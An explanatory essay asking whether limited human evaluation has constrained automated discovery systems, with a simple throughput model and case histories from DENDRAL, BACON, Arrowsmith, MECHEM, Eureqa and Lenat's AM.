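# Does human evaluation limit automated research? The record of discovery systems from 1965 to 2026

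## What it means for human evaluation to limit a discovery system

A discovery system is a computer program that proposes new scientific laws, mathematical concepts, conjectures, proofs, designs or research papers. Researchers have built them since the 1960s, when the DENDRAL project at Stanford set out to infer the structure of organic molecules from instrument readings. By 2000 such programs had contributed to many results in refereed journals, as Langley recounts in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery* (2024). Each proposal is a candidate until someone evaluates it, which means deciding whether it is correct, new and interesting. For sixty years people have done most of this evaluation. The question is how much their limited time held the programs back, compared with other causes.

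Forecasters care because the cost of producing research is falling faster than the cost of checking it. Suppose an AI company runs ten thousand automated researchers. If a person must read their output before anyone acts on it, progress may depend on how fast the staff can read, and ten thousand researchers may achieve no more than one thousand would. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) worry about an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers could widen the gap by generating experiments, code and decisions to review at a faster rate. They could also narrow it, since AI systems leave extensive logs, may yield better checking tools, and free people from routine work. Chan and colleagues propose metrics to find out which effect is larger, but do not predict the answer.

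OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's staff use AI agents, says that the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. Evaluation could be one of those tasks, since people at OpenAI still judge which ideas and results to pursue. But the company names computing power as another constraint, and thinks it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

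Academic publishing is already short of evaluators. The preprint server arXiv decided to cap individual submissions (Jones, *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, 2026). After OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once in October 2026, *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argued that human attention could not keep up with the sorting.

### What reviewers decide

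Evaluation includes judgements that take very different amounts of effort. One is correctness, which is whether a candidate is true, is valid or works as stated. In mathematics, checking correctness can take almost no human effort. A formal proof is written so that a proof checker, a small trusted program such as Lean, can verify every step. Once a mathematician has confirmed that the formal statement means what it should, the checking takes no more human time. Empirical claims are harder to check. In *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*, Briggs asks whether a claim is coherent, whether the researchers tested it properly, and whether the result would hold up on new data. Briggs expects software to take over most of the work on the first two questions, which need only existing information. The third requires someone to collect new data.

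A result is novel if nobody knew it already. A program can compare a candidate with its own earlier output, and all five programs that Colton, Bundy and Walsh surveyed in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* had some way of avoiding repetition. Judging whether a result is new to the field requires someone who knows the literature, and that person may be hard to find. Valdes-Perez (1996) pointed out in *Computer science research on scientific discovery* that computer scientists who review a discovery program cannot know enough about every science it might enter, and advised builders to publish in the journals of the science concerned, where specialists would vet the work. Evaluation is therefore often limited by how much time the right specialists have.

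Interestingness is whether a correct candidate is worth knowing. Colton and colleagues note that a program often has to estimate this as soon as it invents a concept, while mathematicians may find out only much later. They give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which could easily have ended up in the appendix of a textbook if it had been easier to prove. Programs therefore rely on measurable proxies for what people want, such as how short a definition is or how different two concepts looked before the program found them equivalent. Human readers do not share a single standard either, and Briggs considers picking out "the best" work to be irreducibly about values.

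A system's results can pass one of these judgements with little human effort and then pile up waiting for the next. If a proof checker certifies a thousand theorems overnight, someone still has to decide which of them are interesting. DeMillo and Lipton go further and argue that a theorem deserves belief only after people have read, criticised, generalised and absorbed it. That seems wrong about correctness, since a checked proof is correct whether or not anyone reads it, but it fairly describes how a result becomes part of what mathematicians know and use.

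### Where people come in

People make these judgements before, during and after a run, and the early ones are easy to overlook. In Langley's definition of the discovery task, the program is given the data, the background knowledge and the space of candidates to search, and it only has to find candidates that describe or explain the observations. Somebody has to choose the domain, obtain the data, settle on a representation (the notation in which the program can express a candidate) and decide what counts as a good score. Epstein writes in *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery* that discovery "becomes nearly effortless" given the right representation, which implies that whoever chose it deserves much of the credit. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) reserves the name "hard problem" for the early work of deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and what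 constraints it must meet.

During a run, people can steer the program by changing what it works on next. A user of AM, a 1976 program that invented mathematical concepts, could stop it and name a concept, and much of the search would then focus on that concept. Steering is still common. OpenAI found that, over six months of 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. After a run, people select the candidates worth pursuing, prove or test them, and work out what they mean.

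Builders of discovery systems have argued for decades about whether human help counts against a program. *The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge* (Langley, 1998) identified five steps at which developers or users can influence a system, and recommended such intervention as the best way to use discovery software. Valdes-Perez thought that a program's lack of full autonomy was no more damning than a scientist having co-authors. That seems right for credit, but for throughput it matters when people help. Choosing a representation takes the same effort whether the program produces ten candidates or ten million. The work of steering grows with the number of runs, and the work of selection grows with the number of candidates people look at.

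This gives builders a reason to move judgement earlier. Colton and colleagues describe this shift in HR, Colton's program for inventing mathematical concepts. At first, a measure of complexity pruned HR's output so that users saw only the more comprehensible results. Later it guided the search towards them, and eventually it restricted the search so that HR could produce nothing else. *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery* (Bridewell and Langley, 2010) describes a program that built models of how variables change over time. The program sometimes scored nonsensical models above plausible ones, so Bridewell and Langley added constraints on the models it could build, which meant making the judgement once instead of repeatedly.

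### A model of throughput

Suppose a system makes *g* candidates a week, and a share *p* of them, its yield, is correct and worth having. Reviewers have *H* hours a week and spend *c* hours on each candidate. They can read *H/c* candidates, or all *g* if there are fewer than that, so:

accepted results per week = *p* × the smaller of *g* and *H/c*

A discovery system has an evaluation bottleneck when more evaluation would raise its accepted output but more candidates of the same quality would not. In the formula, this means *H/c* is smaller than *g*.

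Suppose a system generates *g* = 1,000 candidates a week, of which a fraction *p* = 0.02 are good, and one full-time reviewer has *H* = 40 hours a week and spends *c* = 2 hours on each candidate. The reviewer reads 20 candidates a week and finds on average 0.4 of the 20 good ones, or two every five weeks. Doubling *g* would produce another 20 good candidates a week, but the reviewer would still find only 0.4 on average.

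A filter is an automatic step that discards candidates before a person sees them. Suppose a filter passes 80% of the good candidates and 5% of the bad. Then 16 of the 20 good ones and 49 of the 980 bad ones get through, so about a quarter of the remaining 65 are good. The same 40 hours of evaluation now yield about 4.9 good results, twelve times as many as without the filter, even though it discarded four good candidates.

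| Change to the example | Candidates read per week | Good ones found per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.4 |
| Twice as many candidates | 20 | 0.4 |
| Twice the reviewer hours | 40 | 0.8 |
| Twice the yield | 20 | 0.8 |
| Filter passing 80% of good, 5% of bad | 20 | 4.9 |
| Filter passing 100% of good, 5% of bad | 20 | 5.8 |
| Filter passing 80% of good, 2.5% of bad | 20 | 7.9 |

When good candidates are rare, a filter helps mostly by rejecting bad ones. Halving the share of bad candidates that pass is worth more here than keeping every good one. Evaluation is still a bottleneck with the filter, because reading all 65 candidates that pass would take 130 hours.

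Doubling *g* still changes nothing if the filter is a fixed pass-or-fail test. It can help if the system has a scorer, a program that grades every candidate, because reviewers can then read the top 20 out of 2,000 instead of the top 20 out of 1,000. This works only if the best candidates get the highest scores. If the scorer relies on a poor proxy for quality, a bigger pool mostly supplies candidates that score higher without being better.

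The formula assumes that reviewers spend two hours on each candidate they read and leave the rest unread, but they may instead divide their time among all the candidates. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) considers this case. If researchers produce *k* times as many plausible manuscripts and reviewer capacity stays fixed, each manuscript gets about 1/*k* of the checking. In the example above, each of the 1,000 candidates would get 2.4 minutes. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a formal model of peer review, finds that past a certain level of technology, reviewer capacity and verified knowledge can both decline as research gets easier to produce, even when editors allocate scrutiny as well as possible, and that reviewers who withdraw make the loss worse. When both decline, *H* shrinks as *g* grows, and extra candidates reduce verified knowledge.

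Other changes have the opposite effect. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) proposes that projects explicitly record how their claims, evidence and assumptions support one another, which would lower *c*. Filters are improving too. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports that many colleagues now run drafts through an AI model before posting them. Gehrunger also reports major errors, meaning that a central claim needs reworking, in 5.95% of 656 preprints from before August 2026 and 1.46% of 137 from August and September. The second figure amounts to two preprints, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

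Human evaluation can be a bottleneck even when many of the candidates are good. Briggs expects much of the new, cheap research to be good. If *p* rises to 0.5 in the unfiltered example, the reviewer finds ten good results a week and leaves 490 other good ones unread.

### Other things that could be the limit

Accepted output can stall for reasons that have little to do with reviewers, most obviously weak generation. If *g* is below *H/c*, reviewers run out of candidates to read, and the formula correctly identifies generation as the limit. If *p* is tiny, the formula is misleading. A system with one good candidate in 100,000 meets the definition of an evaluation bottleneck, since more reading would find more discoveries. But a full-time reviewer would need about 96 years to find each one, so it makes more sense to improve the generator. Current AI agents are still weak generators on some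 tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that agents complete 46% of multi-hour research tasks but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that serves models.

A system can also exhaust what its representation can express. A program that starts with 100 concepts and one rule for combining two of them can define at most 10,000 new ones. If it can combine the new concepts too, that limit disappears, but many of the additions may be dull variants. The symptom is that later candidates repeat or trivially extend earlier ones while reviewers have time to spare. Valdes-Perez analysed three discoveries in biology, chemistry and physics that people and programs had made together, and found that each involved a change in the representation of the task.

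Computing power limits both how many candidates a system can generate and how many it can test in software. *TastyBench: Toward Measuring Research Taste in LLM* treats research taste (skill at choosing problems, experiments and ideas that prove worthwhile) as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from fewer runs. Picking the experiment is a judgement of interestingness, made before there are any results. The rival explanations therefore overlap, since a laboratory short of computing power may also be short of good evaluation.

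Physical experiments can also be the limit. If checking candidates requires a furnace that can process 10 samples a week, a reviewer who could evaluate 20 is idle half the time, and hiring a second reviewer wouldn't speed up the work. Briggs expects handling information to get cheaper much faster than interacting with the world, which would make this limit more common. In the 1990s, the builders of discovery systems whom Valdes-Perez knew had trouble even getting promising data.

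Comparing tasks that are easy to check with tasks that are not does not settle whether human evaluation limits a discovery system. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that, with suitable tools, public AI models as of March 2026 could succeed about half the time on one class of easily checked software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. That is far beyond what the same systems manage on other kinds of tasks. But easy checking also helps the system generate better work, because the system can find and repair its own mistakes and developers can train on the results. Success on these tasks would therefore be expected whether evaluation or generation had been the limit.

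### How much the history can show

There are few cases. Langley's 1998 paper reports seven novel computer-aided discoveries across the sciences, and only two of the five mathematical programs in the survey by Colton and colleagues had added anything to mathematics. Both lists also favour published successes. A published discovery may not come with a count of the other candidates its program produced, and nobody can calculate *g* or *p* without that count.

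Much of the testimony comes from people describing their own work. One of the two successful programs in Colton's survey was HR, which Colton wrote. Valdes-Perez's best example of a machine discovery came from MECHEM, his own chemistry program. Critics disputed the accuracy of the published account of AM, and AM's builder replied. This doesn't make the reports false, and publication in a chemistry or mathematics journal is some protection, since the referees there have less reason to admire the program. But a builder's statement about how little help a program needed deserves more suspicion than a theorem that someone else later proved.

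Many early systems were built to model how scientists think. A program that rediscovers a known law for that purpose gives reviewers nothing new to accept, however fast they read. Langley also observes that research has focused almost exclusively on separate components of discovery, with little attention to combining them. People did the remaining steps because nobody had tried to automate them, so heavy human involvement in an old case may show only which steps the builder left out of the program.

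## Programs that searched scientific data, 1965 to 2009

### DENDRAL

DENDRAL's builders recorded in detail which steps they automated and which they left to chemists. A chemist can find out fairly easily which atoms an unknown organic compound contains, but it is harder to establish how they join together. One source of evidence is the mass spectrometer, which bombards a sample with electrons, breaks its molecules into charged fragments and records how many fragments there are of each mass. The chemist then has to work out the structure of the whole molecule from these fragments.

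In 1964 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg devised an algorithm that lists every way of joining a given set of atoms without forming rings, subject only to the number of bonds each atom can make. *Applications-oriented AI Research* (Bennett, Buchanan and colleagues, 1979) describes how DENDRAL shortened these long lists in three stages. First, planning rules used the molecule's spectrum to infer which fragments it must contain and which it could not. The generator then built candidate molecules piece by piece within those constraints. Finally, the program simulated how each candidate would break up in a spectrometer and ranked them by how well the simulated spectra matched the real one. For one molecule with eight carbon atoms and one oxygen, planning reduced 790 possible structures to three.

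*Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Organic Chemistry* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1980) gives figures for the amino acid leucine, which the program analyzed without the planning stage. Leucine's atoms can fit together in about 10,000 ways. Rules about chemical stability reduced these to 3,275, and a crude theory of fragmentation, applied during generation, reduced them to 288. Comparing predicted spectra with the real one left eleven structures, among which the correct one tied for second place.

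These filters worked because chemists had supplied the knowledge in them, which took thousands of hours to encode. Someone could type in the rules for a simple new class of compounds in a few minutes, but a chemist who knew the class might need a week or two to decide what the rules should be.

Chemists also had work to do after a run. In 1976 the project introduced CONGEN, a generator that could handle rings and took its constraints directly from the chemist. It could easily produce a hundred or more structures that met these constraints. The limit at this stage was usually experimental evidence. All the structures agreed with the evidence so far, so the chemist could not identify the right one by reading the list more carefully and needed another laboratory result. For example, if removing water from the compound gave three different products, a companion program could simulate that reaction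 on every candidate and discard those that would not give three.

There was little need to judge whether a result was interesting, because the chemist had already decided that the compound was worth identifying. The surplus candidates could also be useful, because a chemist who publishes a structure is claiming to have ruled out the alternatives. When the DENDRAL team ran CONGEN on one published problem, it found four other plausible structures that met the stated constraints.

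### Meta-DENDRAL

Getting fragmentation rules out of experts was slow, so in 1970 the team began work on Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned the rules from spectra of known molecules. Its candidate rules were general statements about which bonds break, much closer to scientific laws than a single molecular structure is.

The chemist chose a family of related compounds, supplied their spectra and drew the skeleton they had in common. The chemist also set limits on what could happen in the spectrometer, such as whether double bonds could break and how many hydrogen atoms could move between fragments. One family was the monoketoandrostanes, which are steroids with one oxygen atom double-bonded to a ring carbon. With the chosen settings their skeleton could break in 36 ways. The program then worked in three steps:

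1. It looked for breaks that would explain each important peak in each spectrum, and collected the evidence for each break across all the molecules.
2. It searched for general rules, starting from "any bond breaks" and adding one detail at a time, such as the type of a neighbouring atom. It kept a more specific rule only if that rule predicted fewer fragments per molecule and still applied to at least half of the molecules. The rule also had to cover as many molecules as the rule it came from, unless the earlier rule had been far too general.
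3. It merged overlapping rules, tightened those that made false predictions and loosened those that were needlessly narrow. This typically turned 25 to 100 rules into 8 to 12.

In the last step the program graded each rule with a formula:

score = *I* × (*P* + *U* − 2*N*)

Here *P* is the number of times the spectra confirmed the rule, *U* is the number of times no other rule explained the same peak, *N* is the number of failed predictions, and *I* is the average strength of the confirming peaks. One rule was that monoketoandrostanes lose a methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens). It had 26 confirmations, all unique, and no failures, with an average strength of 1.62, so it scored about 84. After choosing the best rule, the program removed the peaks it explained and rescored the other rules, so a rule received no credit for peaks that a better one had already explained.

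This scorer measured fit and redundancy. Chemists mostly dealt with whether rules would be interesting before the run, through the limits they set. They could ask to see rules that mentioned nitrogen before the more numerous and generally duller rules about carbon and hydrogen alone. Bennett and colleagues defend these limits by arguing that meaningless associations in such data far outnumber important ones, so a purely statistical program would bury the good rules among meaningless ones. But the limits also meant that the program could find rules only within a framework chemists already accepted.

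The team first tested Meta-DENDRAL on known cases. From the spectra of 11 amines, it produced five rules, all of which chemists already knew. From 10 estrogens, it produced eight, five already in the literature and three new but plausible. The team then tried three families of ketoandrostanes for which nobody had published rules. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Chemical Inference. XXII* (Buchanan and Smith, 1976) reported the results in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*.

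Lindsay and colleagues tested whether each set of new rules could identify the right molecule from its spectrum. The rules for molecules with two oxygens ranked the correct molecule first out of 55 candidates in three of nine cases, and between third and sixteenth in the other six. The program had learned these rules from nine spectra, probably of the same nine molecules, which would make the test easy. The rules for molecules with one oxygen did worse, reliably identifying only two molecules. A later version of the program, which used a different kind of spectroscopy, identified molecules that were not in its training data.

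Once the spectra had been collected, setting up a Meta-DENDRAL run took less than an hour, but interpreting the results and refining the settings could take chemists weeks. That looks like an evaluation bottleneck, although refining the settings partly meant repairing the generator. When Lindsay and colleagues list the limits of their approach, they stress the difficulty of inventing a generator and finding rules of thumb to guide it, followed by slow computation and the program's lack of information about molecular geometry, but they do not mention the time it took to read the output. The supply of spectra must also have mattered, since the team had only eight for the 165 possible molecules with three oxygens.

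### BACON and Kepler's third law

Meta-DENDRAL needed extensive knowledge of chemistry. BACON, which Langley introduced in 1977 and then developed with Herbert Simon and others, was designed to find laws with very little knowledge of the subject. It searched a table of numbers for a combination of columns that stayed constant. *Automated Scientific Discovery* (Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) describes how it found Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun, *D*, to the time it takes to orbit, *P*.

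BACON relied on two rules of thumb. It tried the ratio of two quantities if they rose together, and their product if one rose while the other fell. The table shows the steps with modern figures, using the earth's distance from the sun and the earth's year as units.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
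| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 | 0.324 | 3.088 | 1.000 |

Distance and period rise together, so BACON tries *D*/*P*. That falls as *D* rises, so BACON multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*, which rises. Because one ratio falls as the other rises, it multiplies them to get *D*³/*P*². The last column varies by only about 0.3%, mostly because of rounding. BACON accepts a quantity as constant if it varies by less than a set tolerance, so the program checks its own result, but a person has to choose the tolerance. If the tolerance is too tight, BACON misses the law because of measurement error, and if it is too loose, BACON accepts false laws.

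David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that people had already done the hard part. BACON received only the two variables that mattered, in clean columns. Kepler had to work out which quantities to compare, and he had earlier tried to explain the planets' distances by fitting regular solids between their orbits.

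BACON's developers replied in effect that choosing variables is the same kind of work as BACON already did. *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, by Bradshaw, Simon and Langley, argued that the theory that explains ordinary problem solving also explains discovery. The group's later book extended this to the search for new problems, representations and measuring instruments. On that view, BACON automated one kind of search, and other programs could automate the rest. Valdes-Perez added that all scientists rely on problems their predecessors solved, so a program should not be criticised for doing the same.

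In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary figures without telling them what the numbers represented, and four found Kepler's law. This supports Simon's view that the search itself is ordinary problem solving. It also supports the critics, since a step that people can manage in one laboratory session is unlikely to be what took Kepler so long.

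I think the critics have the stronger argument about what limited BACON's output. BACON rediscovered more than a dozen laws, but all of them were long accepted, so there was nothing new to evaluate. It lacked suitable tables of data from unsolved problems. It also assumed that an experimenter could vary two quantities while holding everything else fixed, which is often impossible.

Later programs relaxed that assumption. Lagrange (1993) could use observations alone to find equations for systems that change over time. Its successor Lagramge (1997) let users specify which terms made sense together, and researchers applied it to phytoplankton growth. Kramer and colleagues note that computer scientists and subject experts had to work together to write these specifications, so human judgement was again needed before the program ran.

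### Swanson's links between literatures

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for discoveries in published papers instead of measurements. Suppose one group of researchers has shown that A affects B, and another has shown that B affects C. If the groups do not read each other's papers, perhaps nobody has noticed that A might affect C.

In 1986 Swanson found such a case. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Papers on Raynaud's disease, in which blood flow to the fingers and toes shuts down in the cold, reported that patients' blood tended to be unusually viscous. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help. Three years later, a controlled trial found that it helped patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not the others. In 1988 Swanson linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through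 eleven such indirect connections. Later trials of magnesium gave mixed results.

The early searches depended heavily on Swanson's own reading. He and Neil Smalheiser then built Arrowsmith, a program that compares two sets of papers and lists the terms they share. The number of possible links grows quickly. If a disease leads to 300 intermediate terms, and each of those leads to 50 substances, a person faces up to 15,000 chains, most of them trivial or already familiar. Arrowsmith used a long list of overly general words to ignore, but someone with medical knowledge still had to read the remaining links and decide whether they made biological sense.

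Of the programs in this section, those that searched the literature come closest to being limited only by human evaluation, at least until someone picks a hypothesis to test. The programs generate links easily, but picking out a good one takes expertise. After that, the clinical trial becomes the limit, since it takes far longer than reading the list of links.

### MECHEM and publishable results

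Valdes-Perez asked what allowed a few programs to produce results that scientific journals would accept. In *Principles of Human-Computer Collaboration for Knowledge Discovery in Science* (1999), he wrote that the results should be novel, interesting, plausible and intelligible. He used these four requirements to compare several programs, including Arrowsmith and his own MECHEM.

MECHEM proposes reaction mechanisms, the series of simple steps by which starting materials turn into products. Some steps involve short-lived substances that nobody has observed. The program begins with the simplest mechanisms that could account for the products and adds steps or unobserved substances only when necessary. Its results can be novel because the systematic search can find mechanisms that chemists have overlooked. They are interesting because a chemist chose a reaction whose mechanism was in doubt, and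 intelligible because each is a list of reaction steps in the usual notation.

Judging plausibility takes the most human effort. A chemist finds a fault in one of the proposed mechanisms and gives it to the program as a new constraint. The program then discards every other mechanism with the same fault, so rejecting one candidate may remove hundreds. This works only when the chemist can describe the fault in terms the program can use.

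*Some Recent Human-Computer Discoveries in Science and What Accounts for Them* (Valdes-Perez, 1995) points out that the new representations behind such discoveries need not be new to science as a whole and can borrow pieces from elsewhere in natural or computer science. These representations give the program an unexplored space to search, and the four requirements determine whether anyone will want what it finds. Even so, Valdes-Perez conceded in 1996 that no program had yet solved a major scientific problem.

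### Measuring interestingness in data mining

In the 1990s, data-mining programs began to extract very large numbers of rules from business and medical databases. A typical rule has the form "records with A usually also have B". Since nobody could read all the rules, researchers devised dozens of formulas for ranking them. Common formulas measure how often records with A also have B, or how much more often they do than expected by chance.

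These formulas can give high scores to rules that people have no interest in. In a hospital database, the rule "pregnant patients are women" is always true and, if half of all patients are women, twice as accurate as guessing. It would score well on both measures, but no doctor would want to read it. Meta-DENDRAL avoided much of this problem by building chemical knowledge into its search, which a general-purpose mining program cannot do.

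In *Evaluating the Correlation between Objective Rule Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest* (2005), Deborah Carvalho, Alex Freitas and Nelson Ebecken mined rules from eight real data sets, asked users who knew the data how interesting the rules were, and compared the answers with the rankings from eleven interestingness formulas. The correlations varied widely between data sets, and no formula reliably matched the users' judgement across all of them. Such a formula may still be useful as a rough filter, but someone has to check it against human ratings for each new kind of data.

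### Eureqa

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University published *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, which described the method behind the program Eureqa. They filmed swinging pendulums and masses on springs, converted the films into numbers, and had the program search for mathematical expressions whose values stayed constant during the motion. The program used symbolic regression, which starts with random formulas, keeps the ones that fit best, and repeatedly alters and recombines them.

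An expression can stay constant without being a physical law. For example, sin²θ + cos²θ equals 1 for every angle, so it is constant for any pendulum but gives no information about how the pendulum moves. Schmidt and Lipson therefore also required an equation to predict how a small change in one variable went with a small change in another, a test that trivial identities fail. The program then gave its users a short list of equations, from simple and rough to complicated and accurate. These equations included known laws, such as the conservation of energy.

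People could read such a list in minutes, and physicists already knew what the answers should look like, so evaluation did not limit these demonstrations. Researchers disagreed about how much of the result the set-up had supplied. Schmidt and Lipson wrote that the program used no prior knowledge of physics or geometry. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer replied in a 2012 comment that the rule for scoring candidates already contained physics, including Newton's second law and Hamilton's equations, which describe how a system's energy determines its motion.

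The choice of variables mattered too, as it had with BACON. When the program received positions and velocities, it tended to find energy laws, and when it also received accelerations, it could find equations of motion. The result was not trivial, because the program still had to find the right formula among a vast number of wrong ones. But to apply it to a system that nobody understood, someone would have had to guess which quantities to measure and what sort of law to reward. Kramer and colleagues report that, even with better methods, symbolic regression works only on systems with a few variables.

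## AM and Eurisko, 1976 to 1984

Douglas Lenat wrote AM for his doctorate at Stanford. Unlike DENDRAL, which had a molecule to identify, and BACON, which had a table of numbers to explain, AM had no set problem to solve. It started with some elementary ideas about sets and was designed to define new mathematical concepts, find examples of them and propose conjectures about them. It therefore needed a way to rate what was worth working on, and it was one of the first attempts to automate judgements of interestingness. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also change the rules it worked by. Both programs started well and then stalled, and researchers disagreed about why for the next decade.

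### How AM chose what to work on

*AM* (Lenat, 1976), the thesis that introduced the program, describes 115 starting concepts, such as set, union, deletion and equality. The program stored each concept as a form with about 25 slots, including its definition, examples, generalisations, conjectures and numerical worth. Most of the slots were blank at first, and all AM did was fill them in. When it found a sufficiently promising idea, it created a new form for that idea, with more blanks to fill.

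About 240 heuristics, or rules of thumb, guided this work. According to one of them, if at least ten times as many objects failed a test as passed it, a weaker version of the test might be more interesting. A heuristic like this added a task to a list called the agenda, along with a reason for doing it. AM scored each task on the number of reasons supporting it and on numerical values for the concept, the slot and the proposed action, then carried out the task with the highest score. The agenda could hold as many as 4,000 tasks, according to Colton and colleagues, so the order in which AM did them mattered.

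Other heuristics rated concepts. One, as Colton and colleagues paraphrase it, was "A concept is interesting if there are some interesting conjectures about it." Another marked a concept as dull if AM had searched for examples several times and found hardly any. A third was "A concept is interesting if all examples satisfy a rarely-satisfied predicate" (a predicate is a test that an object either passes or fails). AM could apply all three without any information about what mathematicians care about. Heuristics could also conflict, since one rated a concept with no examples as dull while another rated the conjecture that it had none as interesting.

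### From sets to Goldbach's conjecture

AM arrived at numbers by weakening its definition of equality. It picked pairs of objects at random and tested whether they were equal. They rarely were, so AM applied its heuristic for weakening tests that are rarely passed. One way to check that two lists are equal is to compare their first items and then do the same with the rest. Without the step that compares items, the procedure only checks whether the lists have the same length. From this AM constructed a set of standard objects, one for each length, which Lenat named "Numbers".

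AM then derived addition from joining collections together, and it reached multiplication in four separate ways. Reversing multiplication gave factors and divisors. *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) prints what AM did next in one run. It looked for numbers with very few divisors, because one of its heuristics recommended extreme cases. It found none with zero divisors, only the number 1 with one, 24 numbers with two (these are primes), and 11 with three. All 11 were perfect squares, such as 49, whose divisors are 1, 7 and 49. AM took their square roots and found that each root had exactly two divisors, as 7 does. This pattern was unlikely to be a coincidence, so AM raised the ratings of the concepts involved.

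The same heuristics led AM to split numbers into factors and into sums. In this way it arrived at the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, which states that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

AM could not prove either statement, since it had no concept of proof. It only tested conjectures on examples, including extreme ones. A person had little to check, though, because the best conjectures were already famous.

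### Lenat's tally and experiments

In *Evaluating AM* (1978), an archived copy of the thesis chapter that assesses the program, Lenat counted about 200 new concepts that AM produced. About 130 were acceptable, meaning that a mathematician might have considered them, and about two dozen of those were significant. The other 60 or 70 concepts were worthless, including an operation that checks whether two objects are equal and then inserts the answer, "true" or "false", into a third.

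AM's ratings mostly agreed with Lenat's. All but two of the worthless concepts ended up with much lower ratings than the good ones. AM carried out an average of 1.5 tasks on each worthless concept and about twice as many on each good one, so only about a fifth of this work was spent on worthless concepts. That is impressive for such simple rules. But Lenat both wrote the heuristics and judged the concepts, so the agreement may partly show that his taste was consistent.

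The totals also vary between accounts. In the handbook article, Lenat reports about 300 new concepts, half of them well known in mathematics, which is a much higher success rate than two dozen in 200. Colton and colleagues put the limit at around 170. The figures may come from different runs.

Lenat singled out two ideas as new and unexpected. One was the set of numbers that each have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. AM found a pattern in how these numbers break down into primes, and Lenat worked out a small theory of them by hand. It later turned out that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same pattern, though the rest of his results only partly overlapped with Lenat's. The other idea applied Goldbach's conjecture to geometry. With angles of 0, 1 and every prime number of degrees up to 180, you can get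 within one degree of any angle up to 180 by adding two of them. Lenat concluded in the thesis that AM had discovered no mathematics new to the world purely on its own.

To find out which parts of the program mattered, Lenat altered AM and ran it again:

- **Equal ratings.** Lenat gave every concept the same initial worth. AM did noticeably worse, but it did not collapse.
- **Random tasks.** Lenat made AM alternate between the best task on the agenda and a random one. It took twice as long, and people watching no longer found its behaviour rational.
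- **A missing concept.** Without equality, AM never reached numbers. It was less fragile elsewhere, and could reach primes by more than one route.
- **A new subject.** Lenat added about twenty concepts from plane geometry, which took a day to set up. The old heuristics still worked, and AM found similar triangles and parallel lines.

The result with random tasks suggests that the order of the agenda mattered. If half the tasks are random and contribute nothing, the program should take twice as long.

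Lenat could not test the heuristics so easily. AM got all its tasks from them, so it would have done nothing without them. The code for many of them was also intertwined, which made it hard to record what each one contributed.

### How much of the work was Lenat's

Lenat wrote that every discovery in the thesis came from "totally unguided runs". A user who guided AM as well as possible could make it two or three times faster, but only by steering it towards results the user already knew. Even when a user marked sets as more interesting than numbers, AM produced only elementary facts about finite sets and never reached infinite sets.

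Colton and colleagues instead write that AM "relied heavily on input from the user", because it could invent so few concepts in a run that it needed help to find good ones. Of its 43 heuristics for rating concepts, 33 based the rating on interest carried over from elsewhere, so a user who named one concept could raise the ratings of a family of related ones. If Lenat had named division, for example, AM would have become much more likely to find primes.

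Both accounts could be accurate if Lenat did not count naming as guidance. In the handbook article, he writes that AM acted alone while a user watched and occasionally renamed concepts for the user's own benefit. In the printed run, the user renamed the numbers with two divisors "Primes", but only after AM had defined them and raised their rating. AM listed three reasons for its next task, and none was the new name. So this renaming did not lead AM to primes, though it may have influenced what came later. The user had also renamed other concepts before the excerpt begins. Lenat's list of experiments does not include a run without renaming, which would have helped to settle the matter.

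The name "Numbers" is the most important case. AM arrived at the concept through a heuristic called CANONIZE. Take the lists (a, b, c) and (x, y, z), which have the same length but are not equal. CANONIZE looked for a transformation *f* that would make two lists equal exactly when they had started out the same size:

same-size(*x*, *y*) if and only if equal(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*))

The transformation AM found replaces every item in a list with the symbol T, so two lists of three items both become (T, T, T). In *Discovery Systems* (1986), Ken Haase, who rebuilt Eurisko at MIT as a program called Cyrano, objects that AM never represented the class of all three-item lists, which is what makes (T, T, T) a good stand-in for the number three. AM had only the Ts, and Lenat connected them to numbers by renaming them.

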